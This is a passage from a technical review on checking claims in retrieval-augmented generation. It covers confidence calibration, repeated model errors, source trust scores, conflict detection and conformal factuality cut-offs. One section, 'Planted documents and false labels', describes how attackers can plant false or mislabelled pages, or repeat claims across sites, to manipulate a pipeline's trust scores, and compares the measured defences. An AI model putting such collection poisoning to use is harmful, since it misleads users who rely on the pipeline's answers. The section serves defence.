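Averaging the two signals (the combination formula with a = 0.5) gave no reliable gain. The models made only nine and eight errors, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between stated confidence and agreement is large, but three repeated answers allow only four scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), which leaves many ties. Bouchard and colleagues used more answers and continuous probabilities, which may explain why agreement did better in their tests.

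The wording of the request also affects the score. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request, or asked for the probability of being wrong, the scores for 4% to 9% of the same answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A pipeline should therefore fix the prompt before fitting any correction.

They also had DeepSeek Flash write 100 claims about 20 people, with a confidence score for each. Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims and contradicted five. The average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones. Five errors are too few for a firm estimate, but the model's high confidence in them is a reason not to rely on these scores alone.

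Stated confidence is much more reliable from some models than from others. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports median expected calibration errors (ECEs) on text labelling of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 language models tested all had errors above 0.157. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, including a recent one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst score at 0.367.

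*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) is the closest test to a document pipeline. Six models answered 41 finance and insurance questions, three times each, from a folder of invented documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5 gave most of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Those answers averaged 94.5% confidence, and 94.8% of them were right. Its lower ratings were less reliable. Across the folders with and without irrelevant documents, only 65% of the answers it rated between 80% and 89% were right. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers, such as "$8.4M" where the answer key had "$8.4 million", so the true overconfidence is probably smaller.

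Wang, Luo and colleagues offer one explanation for overconfidence. They sampled answers from three small reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and that high values were common even on wrong answers. Training one of the models with a reward for calibrated confidence lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The model rarely stated low confidence, so the training could rarely reward it.

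Their remedy is to train the model on a wider spread of confidence values before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of answers that were right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets a target of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.4. This initial training improved both calibration and ranking with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. The training requires access to the model's weights, which users of commercial models don't have.

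Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Builders therefore have to measure calibration themselves on labelled claims, and measure it again when the model changes.

An external verifier may give better-calibrated confidence scores from the start. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the share of checks that an answer passed had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093 on 958 items, compared with 0.139 for the models' stated confidence.

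### Errors that a model makes every time

Frequency can expose an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If a model always writes that the Harwick bridge cost £40,000, the claim has a frequency of 1 after five answers or 5,000, whether or not it is true. Rescaling doesn't help, because it gives every claim with a frequency of 1 the same new score.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, study errors that a model repeats when asked the same question again, which they call self-consistent errors. They asked models each question once in the ordinary way and 15 more times with random sampling, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. They tested a detector that measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for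 self-consistent errors, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

Both of the newer models in Meyer and colleagues' study also repeated some of their mistakes. All three extra answers agreed with the original answer for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Sonnet 5's eight.

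Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. On a set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also cut the average share of problems that the models mostly got wrong from 37% to 14%, so it is still worth using, but agreement between answers is less useful for detecting the errors that remain. Althoubi also weighted votes by confidence in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

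On hard questions, a model's answers can often agree and still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers to graduate-level science questions with four options. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller test of Claude models, the figure was 36% for Opus 4.7 and 20% for Sonnet 4.6. Some of this agreement came from the order of the options, so the rates may not apply to claims in ordinary text.

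A second model can catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same self-consistent errors as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made them. On science questions, adding signals from inside a second model raised the AUROC of their best detector for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Ding found more overlap, in line with the shared errors Kim and colleagues measured. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, versus 27% to 38% expected by chance. Ding's questions had only four options, which makes matching errors more likely than in free text.

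A verifier that checks claims against a relevant document can reject an error, such as the wrong cost for the bridge, no matter how often the model repeats it. This check fails when the document contains the same error.

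## Scoring trust in sources and handling disagreement

Source documents can themselves contain errors, so a pipeline can give each source a trust score and use it to discount unreliable documents and weigh sources that disagree. A developer can assign the score by type of source or estimate it from how often the source agrees with others.

### Scores by type of source

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave every document in a collection of health texts a score that depended only on its type:

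| Type of source | Trust score |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed article | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Their program multiplies each document's similarity to the question by this score and keeps the five documents with the highest results. A blog post with a similarity of 0.80 gets 0.40 and falls below a government page with a similarity of 0.60, which gets 0.54. The program starts from the 15 most similar documents, because reordering only the five most similar would leave the same five.

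On 120 documents and ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. A document counted as relevant if it matched the question's topic, so the gain doesn't show that the chosen documents were more accurate. It probably arose because documents on the right topics tended to come from highly scored types, which may not hold in another collection.

The scores are the researchers' own estimates, and the method assumes that bad sources are labeled as bad. It also gives every newspaper the same score, however careful its reporting.

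### Scores from agreement between sources

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, score each source individually by comparing its answers with those of other sources. Their system, RA-RAG, does this before it answers any user's question:

1. A model writes questions that the documents should answer, such as "What causes COVID-19?"
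2. The model answers each question once per source, using only that source's documents, or replies "I don't know".
3. A verifier compares each answer with the documents, and the program changes poorly supported answers to "I don't know".
4. The program groups answers that mean the same thing and holds a vote on each question. In the first round, every source has a weight of 1.
5. Each source's reliability becomes the share of its answers that matched the winning answer, leaving out "I don't know".
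6. The program converts reliability into a new weight and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

The conversion in step 6 is:

weight = N × reliability − 1

N is the largest number of different answers the sources could give, which is usually the number of sources. With five sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 3.5 and one of 0.4 gives a weight of 1, so one source at 0.9 outvotes three at 0.4. A source with a reliability below 0.2 gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against its own answer.

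RA-RAG queries sources from most to least reliable until four have answered the user's question, then takes a weighted vote among those four. With 1,000 sources, this needed about nine model calls per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy fell only from 0.780 to 0.768.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on nine artificial sources. Good sources gave true information 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each source had documents on about 60% of the questions. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

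| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Majority vote | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.740 | 0.737 |
| 3 | 0.503 | 0.686 | 0.717 |
| 5 | 0.409 | 0.557 | 0.672 |
| 7 | 0.294 | 0.327 | 0.558 |

With seven bad sources, RA-RAG did as well as a version given each source's true reliability. Agreement could identify the good sources even though they were heavily outnumbered, because each bad source gave one of nine wrong answers at random. Bad sources therefore seldom agreed with one another, while good ones agreed on the truth.

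The researchers also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their statements against Google News results. For two politicians, the estimates were 0.175 and 0.539, compared with 0.165 and 0.606 based on fact-checkers' verdicts. For an account on X that posts breaking news, the estimate was 0.660 and the true figure was 0.738. The politicians' claims were easier to check because news sites had covered them widely. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to work less well on specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare.

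*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) scores sources by feedback on finished answers instead of by agreement. When a user marks an answer as correct, each source behind it gains points in proportion to how much its text contributed. When the answer is wrong, those sources lose points. In simulations with six sources of uneven quality, the method improved performance by 10.7% over a system that ignored reliability. It needs a steady supply of honest feedback, which a new pipeline won't have.

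A developer can also start with a score for a source's type and update it as the source's claims are checked, so that the source's own record gradually replaces the initial guess. Suppose a newspaper starts at 0.75, and the developer gives that score the same weight as 20 checked claims, 15 of them correct. If 24 of the first 40 claims actually checked are correct, the newspaper's score becomes (15 + 24) / (20 + 40), or 0.65.

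### When sources copy one another

Agreement is good evidence only if the sources reached their answers independently. Suppose the answers yes and no to a question start out equally likely. One source, which is right 90% of the time, answers yes. Six others, each right 60% of the time, answer no.

The first source multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each of the other six multiplies the odds of "no" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the six worked independently, their combined factor is 1.5⁶, or 11.4. The odds of "yes" are then 9/11.4, a probability of 0.44, so "no" is slightly more likely. If all six copied one page, they count as one source, so the odds become 9/1.5, or 6 to 1, and the probability of "yes" rises to 0.86.

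| Independent origins among the six | Combined factor for "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.4 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.86 |

In this example, a single copied page among the six is enough to change the more likely answer.

Copying also distorts trust scores that come from agreement. If the same seven sources answer a long series of yes-or-no questions, the six copies always form the majority, so their estimated reliability is 1. The better source matches them only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), so its estimated reliability is 0.58 instead of 0.9. Repeating the vote doesn't help, because the copies now have even more weight. Hwang and colleagues generated each artificial source independently, so their results don't show how RA-RAG handles copying.

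A pipeline should therefore count origins instead of documents. It can look for long passages that documents share, follow links and phrases such as "according to" back to the first report, and store that origin in the provenance record. Merging equivalent claims doesn't count origins, because a merged cluster shows how many documents state a fact but not how many established it independently. In the earlier drug recall example, three articles report that the FDA classified the recall as Class I, but all three probably rely on the FDA's announcement.

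### How models use information about sources

A developer might put the trust scores in the prompt and leave the writing model to weigh them. Four studies from 2026 tested how models respond to information about sources and found large differences between models and between tasks.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that conflicted on one detail of an invented person, place or thing. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added invented source names. The models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts.

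Repeating the weaker source's table reversed this preference. When a social media account's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different accounts increased the shift only slightly, to 34 points. But when the researchers named both accounts above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, and much less to the number of sources. A pipeline can reduce this effect by giving the model each claim once, with a list of its sources.

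Past accuracy had a much less consistent effect. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 scenarios they wrote. In one test, two sources disagreed. One had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8, no better than chance. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which report the model supported. Then they swapped the records. A model that based its choice on the records would change its answer every time, a shift of 100 points.

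The table gives results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column comes from a separate test of whether reports had independent origins or all came from one record.

| Model | Named the better source | Shift after swapping records | Effect of independent origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
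| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

All six models could identify the more accurate source, but Qwen3.8 27B never changed its choice on that basis. The effect of independent origins also depended on the set-up. In a simpler comparison, where two people passed on either one record or two separate ones, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42 points. A developer can't assume from one test that a model will discount copied reports in other set-ups.

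In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Ruijia Guan (2026) studied how far a good record carries over to other subjects. Six models read about two forecasters in an invented village, one of whom had predicted the river level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10 of 20. Each forecaster then endorsed explanations of local events. Five of the models gave natural explanations, such as goat pens causing a fever, 18 to 30 points more credence on a 100-point scale when the better forecaster endorsed them. The difference was at most 6 points for spiritual explanations of the same events. Part of this gap arose because the models gave spiritual claims almost no credence to begin with, but the gap remained in four of the five models when the prompt described a world where spirits exist. The same caution is useful in a pipeline. A newspaper's record on local politics is weak evidence of its accuracy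 on drug doses, so a trust score should record the subject it covers.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models notice when a source's statistics are impossible. Six models read a group chat in which four sources gave estimates and one disagreed with the rest. Sometimes the dissenter reported an impossibly precise result, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from 2,400 customers, when the interval for a rate of around 75% should be about 3.5 points wide. When the models reviewed this kind of claim on its own, they identified the fault at least 95% of the time. In the group chat, the impossible statistics still had about 74% as much additional influence on the models' estimates as valid statistics.

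The models sometimes noticed the problem. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the narrow interval suspicious in its reasoning, then estimated 52% to 55%, close to the dissenter's 49% and far from the others' 82%. A pipeline should check a source's statistics before the model combines that source with others, and store the result of the check with the claim.

The studies conflict on whether models use a source's record at all. In the study by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, swapping the records moved Qwen3.5 27B's choices by 0.7 points. In Ruijia Guan's, the same model gave 41 points more credence to a new river forecast from the better forecaster. Guan's prompt showed the full log of forecasts and asked for a rating of one claim, while Zhang, Jiang and Lu forced a choice between two conflicting reports. The prominence of the record seems to matter. When Zhang, Jiang and Lu restated the relevant facts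 in the prompt, the effect of swapping records rose from 1 to 26 points for Qwen3.5 27B. Setting out the facts by source and adding an explicit rule for weighing them raised it to 64.

Instructions have also had mixed results. Schuster and colleagues told models to consider credibility and disregard repetition, which helped but usually didn't restore the original preferences. Pradhan and Goley concluded that instructions to check statistics make models distrust valid and impossible figures alike, but their results for some models are better than that. With a checklist naming the exact faults, GPT-5.4's reliance on the dissenter (from 0 for following the other sources to 1 for following the dissenter) fell from 0.48 to 0.26 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 when they were valid. The same checklist increased Qwen 32B's reliance on both. Because the effect varies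 by model, it is safer to calculate the weights in ordinary code and use the model only to write up the result.

### Where to use the trust score

A trust score can affect which documents a pipeline retrieves, how it ranks them, or how it answers. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared these options on 611 real claims. For each claim, GPT-4 had judged that a Google search returned both supporting and refuting pages. Information about each outlet came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. The table gives macro-F1 when the models answered without written reasoning.

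| Use of source information | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove documents from low-credibility sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Add a credibility score to the ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Describe the source beside each paragraph when answering | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Filtering changed little, and credibility ranking made the results worse. Ge and colleagues point out that a credible source may not contain the passage that settles the claim, and that removing a misleading page can remove context needed to judge the claim. The study that found a gain from reranking health documents measured whether documents were on topic, while Ge and colleagues measured whether the final verdict was right, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

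Describing the source during answering raised scores by about 2 points. Adding automatically generated descriptions for outlets that the website didn't cover did not clearly help further. People also found these claims hard. In a small test, four researchers gave the right verdict about half the time, with or without source information, and often answered "unsure".

### Finding disagreements and showing them

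Even a good trust score doesn't justify hiding a serious disagreement between sources. To report one, a pipeline has to detect it, and many checking methods can't because they accept a claim as soon as one document supports it.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, label each claim in an answer against each document separately as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. A claim has a conflict if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it. They compute two scores, and lower is better for both:

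- ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims with a conflict.
- ConflictScore-Ratio is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that support or contradict the claim, averaged over all claims.

Suppose an answer says that the Harwick bridge opened in 1932 and cost £40,000. Three documents support the date and one gives 1934, while two support the cost and none contradicts it. The count score is 1/2, or 0.5. The ratio score is the average of 1/4 and 0, or 0.125. If the answer instead says that most sources give 1932 but one gives 1934, no document contradicts that sentence. Liu and colleagues count partial support as support, so all four documents support it.

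Using this method, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts in 2,293 test items, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. Many of the test documents contained errors that earlier researchers had inserted, which may be easier to find than natural disagreements. However, Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the method's apparent mistakes and found that 28 came from faulty labels in the test data.

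Asking a model to acknowledge disagreement had little effect. When GPT-5.4 mini wrote reports from conflicting documents, 51% of its claims had a conflict, and detailed instructions to hedge and note conflicts reduced this only to 50%. The score may understate the improvement, because splitting "A reports 1932 and B reports 1934" into two claims can leave each with a conflict even though the text gave both dates. A pipeline that names the source in each claim should allow for this when it uses the score.

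Telling the model which conflicts the checker had found worked better than instructing it to consider the evidence carefully. On TruthfulQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% when it answered again with this information, compared with 86.8% under the general instruction. Among the questions with detected conflicts, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. The other three models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points.

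In one case, the model changed a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore to match several retrieved documents, which said that chewing it is illegal. According to the benchmark, only importing and selling it are illegal. ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable. When the researchers first had a model rate the documents' trustworthiness, accuracy for another model, gpt-oss-20b, rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

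Labelling every claim against every document takes a lot of computing, since 20 claims and 10 documents require 200 judgements. CAMS, Shuo Guan's summarising pipeline, compares only claims that seem similar but were not merged, or that share a name or number. It passes both sides of any contradiction it finds to the writing model. On DiverseSumm, 245 groups of news articles chosen for their differing accounts, CAMS reported conflicts that the comparison systems resolved without mentioning them.

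Before a pipeline presents two claims as a dispute, it should check whether both could be true. Two pages may give different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin, because they describe different years. The University of Phoenix and the University of Central Florida can each be the largest in the United States, depending on whether the count includes online students. In such cases the text should give the year or the definition. If the claims do conflict, the text should name each source and mention any known difference in reliability.

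### Planted documents and false labels

Anyone who can add documents to a collection may try to exploit its trust scores. They might plant false pages, give them a respectable label, or repeat a claim across several sites so it appears well supported. The table compares defences that researchers have measured.

| Defence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower scores for weak types of source (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon) | 10 planted pages among 120 health documents | Planted pages took 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16 |
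| Reliability-weighted vote (Hwang and colleagues) | 7 of 9 sources mostly false | Accuracy of 0.558, against 0.327 for a majority vote |
| Robust RAG, which combines keywords from separate passages (Hwang and colleagues) | The same 9 sources | Accuracy of 0.201 |
| Removing answers that a source's documents don't support (Hwang and colleagues) | 4 bad sources with few relevant documents, and 1 good one | Accuracy rose from 0.490 to 0.537 |
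| Training a model to disregard repetition (Schuster and colleagues) | An unattributed claim repeated against a government source | Effect of repetition fell by 79% |

The weighted vote had the largest effect, but it was tested against bad sources that didn't coordinate. Robust RAG did badly because it relies on most retrieved passages being trustworthy. The training result comes from one small model, Gemma 3 4B, whose preference for the government source over an unattributed one also fell by about a quarter.

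Scoring sources by type gave little protection even though the planted pages were labelled correctly, and for two of the ten questions it let in more planted pages than before. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also found that planted pages falsely labelled as respectable types were harder to keep out. A pipeline should therefore use its own list of publishers and the address it downloaded a page from to determine the document's type, and ignore any type stated on the page.

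A trusted source can also become unreliable. Hwang and colleagues warn that someone could take over a reliable account and publish many false statements before the next score update. A developer can watch for a sudden rise in contradictions from one source and hold back its new claims until a person reviews them. New sources should start with low scores, and several that appear together making the same claim should count as one origin until there is evidence that they are independent.

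Lu, Tang and colleagues store their trust scores on a blockchain, a shared public record, so that no single administrator can quietly change them. This doesn't verify whether the feedback behind the scores was honest.

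## Deciding what the model may write

Once claims have scores, the pipeline needs a rule for which of them may appear in the text and what to do with the rest. The simplest is to keep every claim that scores above a cut-off. A developer can choose the cut-off by trial and error, or derive it from labelled answers with conformal factuality, a method that gives a statistical guarantee.

### Options for a claim that scores low

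A claim may score low because it is false, because the pipeline cited the wrong passage, because the wording goes further than the source, or because the verifier made a mistake. The right response depends on the cause.

| Option | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the claim | The text can do without it, or an error would do harm | Losing claims that the verifier wrongly rejected |
| Repair it | The citation is wrong, or the sentence adds a detail | The rewrite may contain a new error |
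| Hedge it | The source supports a weaker version | The hedge may cover for a lack of any evidence |
| Fetch more evidence | No passage found so far deals with the claim | Searches cost money, and the verifier may misjudge good evidence |
| Send it to a person | The claim matters and the program can't settle it | It takes people's time |

Dropping unsupported claims is the easiest option to automate. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system that carries out research and writes it up. The writing model must tag each claim with its evidence, such as a line in the experiment log, or mark it "unsourced". A program then drops unsourced claims and claims with malformed tags, and records a reason code for each. The "unsourced" tag is sensible because a model that has to name a source for every claim may name a wrong one.

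A pipeline loses less text if it tries a repair before dropping anything, as Guan's pipeline, CAMS, does. Guan ran the CAMS repair steps on summaries that a model had written in one go with citations to whole passages. Citation precision rose from 59% to 64%, but recall fell from 70% to 53%, and a rating of how much of the story the summaries covered fell from 0.66 to 0.49. On CAMS's own drafts, the same steps lowered recall by only one point. According to Guan, CAMS can usually repair a failed citation because its sentences come from claims that already have passages attached.

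Hedging works when the source supports a weaker statement. If a company said that its engine "could" cut fuel use, the pipeline can put the "could" back. But adding "reportedly" to "The bridge cost £40,000" doesn't help if no document reports a cost. *ProCARE* (2026) describes a system for automating studies of medical data. For each type of claim, the system has rules that list the evidence the claim needs, the wording it may not use, and any limitation the text must state. For example, the system blocks statements about cost-effectiveness when the data contain no costs. It counts claims without evidence separately from claims whose wording is too strong, so a developer can tell which problem is more common.

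Fetching more evidence helps only if the verifier lacks evidence. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a program rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve and tells the model that proposed the claim why, so the model can try another source. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 62 errors on claims for which evidence existed. In 56 of them, the verifier had the complete evidence and still gave the wrong verdict. In two, some of the evidence had been lost during selection, and the other four were technical failures. This test used document collections selected to include the evidence, so searching again will probably help more often on the open web. Even so, a pipeline should check whether it already has a relevant passage before searching again.

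Human review suits claims where a mistake would have serious consequences. The system in *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) checks text for financial firms and marks each claim as supported, flagged for review or blocked, according to the firm's policy. It checks numbers more strictly, accepting a claim only if the value, unit and scale all match the source.

Reviewing rejected claims by hand can be quick. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the verifier rejected 125, of which 45 were supported. Guan's annotators took an average of nine seconds to check a claim against a short quotation. At that speed, one person could check all 125 in about 19 minutes and restore the 45 supported ones, although rejected claims may take longer to judge than average.

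### Writing from numbered claims

A pipeline that writes from recorded claims can control the text more tightly, because the writing model receives only a numbered list of approved claims, not the documents.

To make the list, CAMS scores each claim for how important it is and how well its own passages support it. It then adds claims one at a time, lowering the score of any claim that resembles one already on the list:

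adjusted score = score − 0.5 × similarity to the closest claim already chosen

CAMS stops when no remaining claim has an adjusted score of at least 0.6. Suppose it has already chosen "The Harwick bridge opened on 4 June 1932". The claim "The Harwick bridge opened in 1932" scores 0.85 but has a similarity of 0.95 to the chosen claim, so its adjusted score is 0.375 and CAMS leaves it out. A claim about the bridge's designer scores 0.80 with a similarity of 0.30, so its adjusted score is 0.65 and CAMS adds it. Raising the threshold of 0.6 makes the summary more faithful to its sources but omits more of the story.

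Once the model has written its draft, a program drops every sentence that doesn't end with a valid identifier from the list. Suppose the list contains g1, the Harwick bridge's opening date, and g2, the traffic on the Elmford bridge:

| Draft sentence | Identifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Harwick bridge opened in June 1932. | g1 | Kept |
| It cost £40,000 to build. | None | Dropped |
| It was soon one of the busiest in the county. | g7, which is not on the list | Dropped |
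| By 1950 it carried 4,000 vehicles a day. | g2 | Passes this check |

The rule removes the invented cost without judging whether it is true. It can't detect that the traffic figure belongs to another bridge, so the verifier has to catch that error. Dropping a sentence can also make later ones unclear. If the program had dropped the sentence about the opening date, readers would not know which bridge the "it" at the start of the next sentence meant.

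Some claims need several sources. *Time and Space* (2026), which deals with assistants that answer questions from a person's own records, requires every factual claim to cite at least one passage, and the cited passages must together support the claim. In one example, a registration slip, a bank transfer and a chat message together show that two people are related, though none of them shows it alone. A rule requiring full support from a single passage would drop that claim. The assistant must also cite the records themselves, not its own notes about how they connect. If the support is incomplete, it must decline to answer or ask the user, because rewording the claim would not add support.

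### Conformal factuality

A developer cannot tell from either approach how often the finished text will be free of errors. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. The method adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set a cut-off with a known error rate.

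The developer first chooses an error allowance, α. An allowance of 20% means that at most one answer in five may contain a wrong claim. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Collect n calibration questions like those the pipeline will receive, and have the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into claims and score every claim.
3. Have people label each claim as right or wrong.
4. Find each answer's safe cut-off, which is the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim. Keeping only the claims that score above it leaves no errors.
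5. Sort the safe cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
6. For each new answer, keep only the claims that score above this cut-off, and have a model join them into a text.

For example, suppose an answer has three correct claims scored 0.92, 0.81 and 0.40, and a wrong claim scored 0.70. Its safe cut-off is 0.70, which removes the wrong claim but also the correct claim scored 0.40.

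The method works with any scores, including how often a claim recurs across repeated answers. The guarantee holds even when the scores are bad, but bad scores raise the cut-off, which removes more good claims.

### An example with nine answers

Suppose nine calibration answers have these safe cut-offs:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe cut-off | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

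The model then writes a new answer with five claims, scored 0.95, 0.82, 0.74, 0.61 and 0.30.

| Error allowance | Position | Cut-off | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 0.70 | 0.95, 0.82 and 0.74 |
| 10% | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, rounded up to 10 | None available | None |

Lowering the error allowance from 20% to 10% removes two of the answer's three remaining claims, because a wrong claim in a single calibration answer scored 0.90. With so few calibration answers, one high-scoring wrong claim can determine how much the pipeline writes.

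An allowance of 5% is impossible here because there is no tenth cut-off. With n labelled answers, the smallest possible allowance is 1/(n + 1), so a developer needs at least 19 labelled answers for 5% and 99 for 1%.

### Why the guarantee holds

For a new question, the guarantee is:

1 − α ≤ probability that every remaining claim is right ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit also assumes that no two safe cut-offs are equal. It shows that the method is not much stricter than the developer asked for.

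The new answer also has a safe cut-off, but nobody knows it because nobody has labelled the answer's claims. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine calibration questions, nothing distinguishes it from them in advance, so its safe cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions when all ten cut-offs are sorted. In eight of those positions, it is no higher than the eighth calibration cut-off, 0.70, so a cut-off of 0.70 removes every wrong claim. The probability of an answer without errors is therefore 8/10.

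The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the ten questions carries no information. This assumption fails if later questions are harder, or if a different model writes the answers. The argument doesn't assume anything about how good the scores are or how the model works, so the method can be used with commercial models whose inner workings are hidden.

The guarantee applies to whole answers. An answer with ten claims counts as a failure if even one is wrong, so an 80% target for answers is much stricter than an 80% target for claims. Mohri and Hashimoto also give a version that accepts an answer if a chosen share of its claims is right, but found only small gains from it.

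The people labelling the calibration claims decide what "right" means. If they check only whether the pipeline's documents support each claim, the guarantee covers only that support, not whether the claims are true.

The guarantee also assumes that the model in step 6 adds nothing when it joins the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto prompted GPT-4 to use only the claims provided, but a prompt can't ensure that it does. They suggest showing readers the list of claims alongside the text, and a pipeline could also run its verifier on the finished sentences.

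### The original results

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, on 50 biographies, 50 search questions and 50 mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves, using Google, after finding many errors in labels from earlier studies.

| Task | Answers without errors before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 30% | 80% | About half |
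| Search questions | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 95% | About a tenth, for a gain of about 15 points |

The starting figure for biographies is approximate, and elsewhere in the paper it is about 25%. Biographies lost the most because GPT-4 invented many details about little-known people. For the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*. For the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, the filter removed every claim, and the final answer was a recommendation to use a search engine.

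These results are from an old model that answered from memory. They show that the method could remove most errors and still leave a usable text, but how much text a current pipeline would lose depends on its model, scores and documents.

### What an average guarantee leaves open

The guarantee holds on average over all questions. If half of a pipeline's questions are about famous people and half about obscure ones, the pipeline could meet an 80% target with 95% on the famous people and 65% on the obscure ones. A developer who needs the target to hold for each group can calibrate a separate cut-off for each, which requires more labelled answers.

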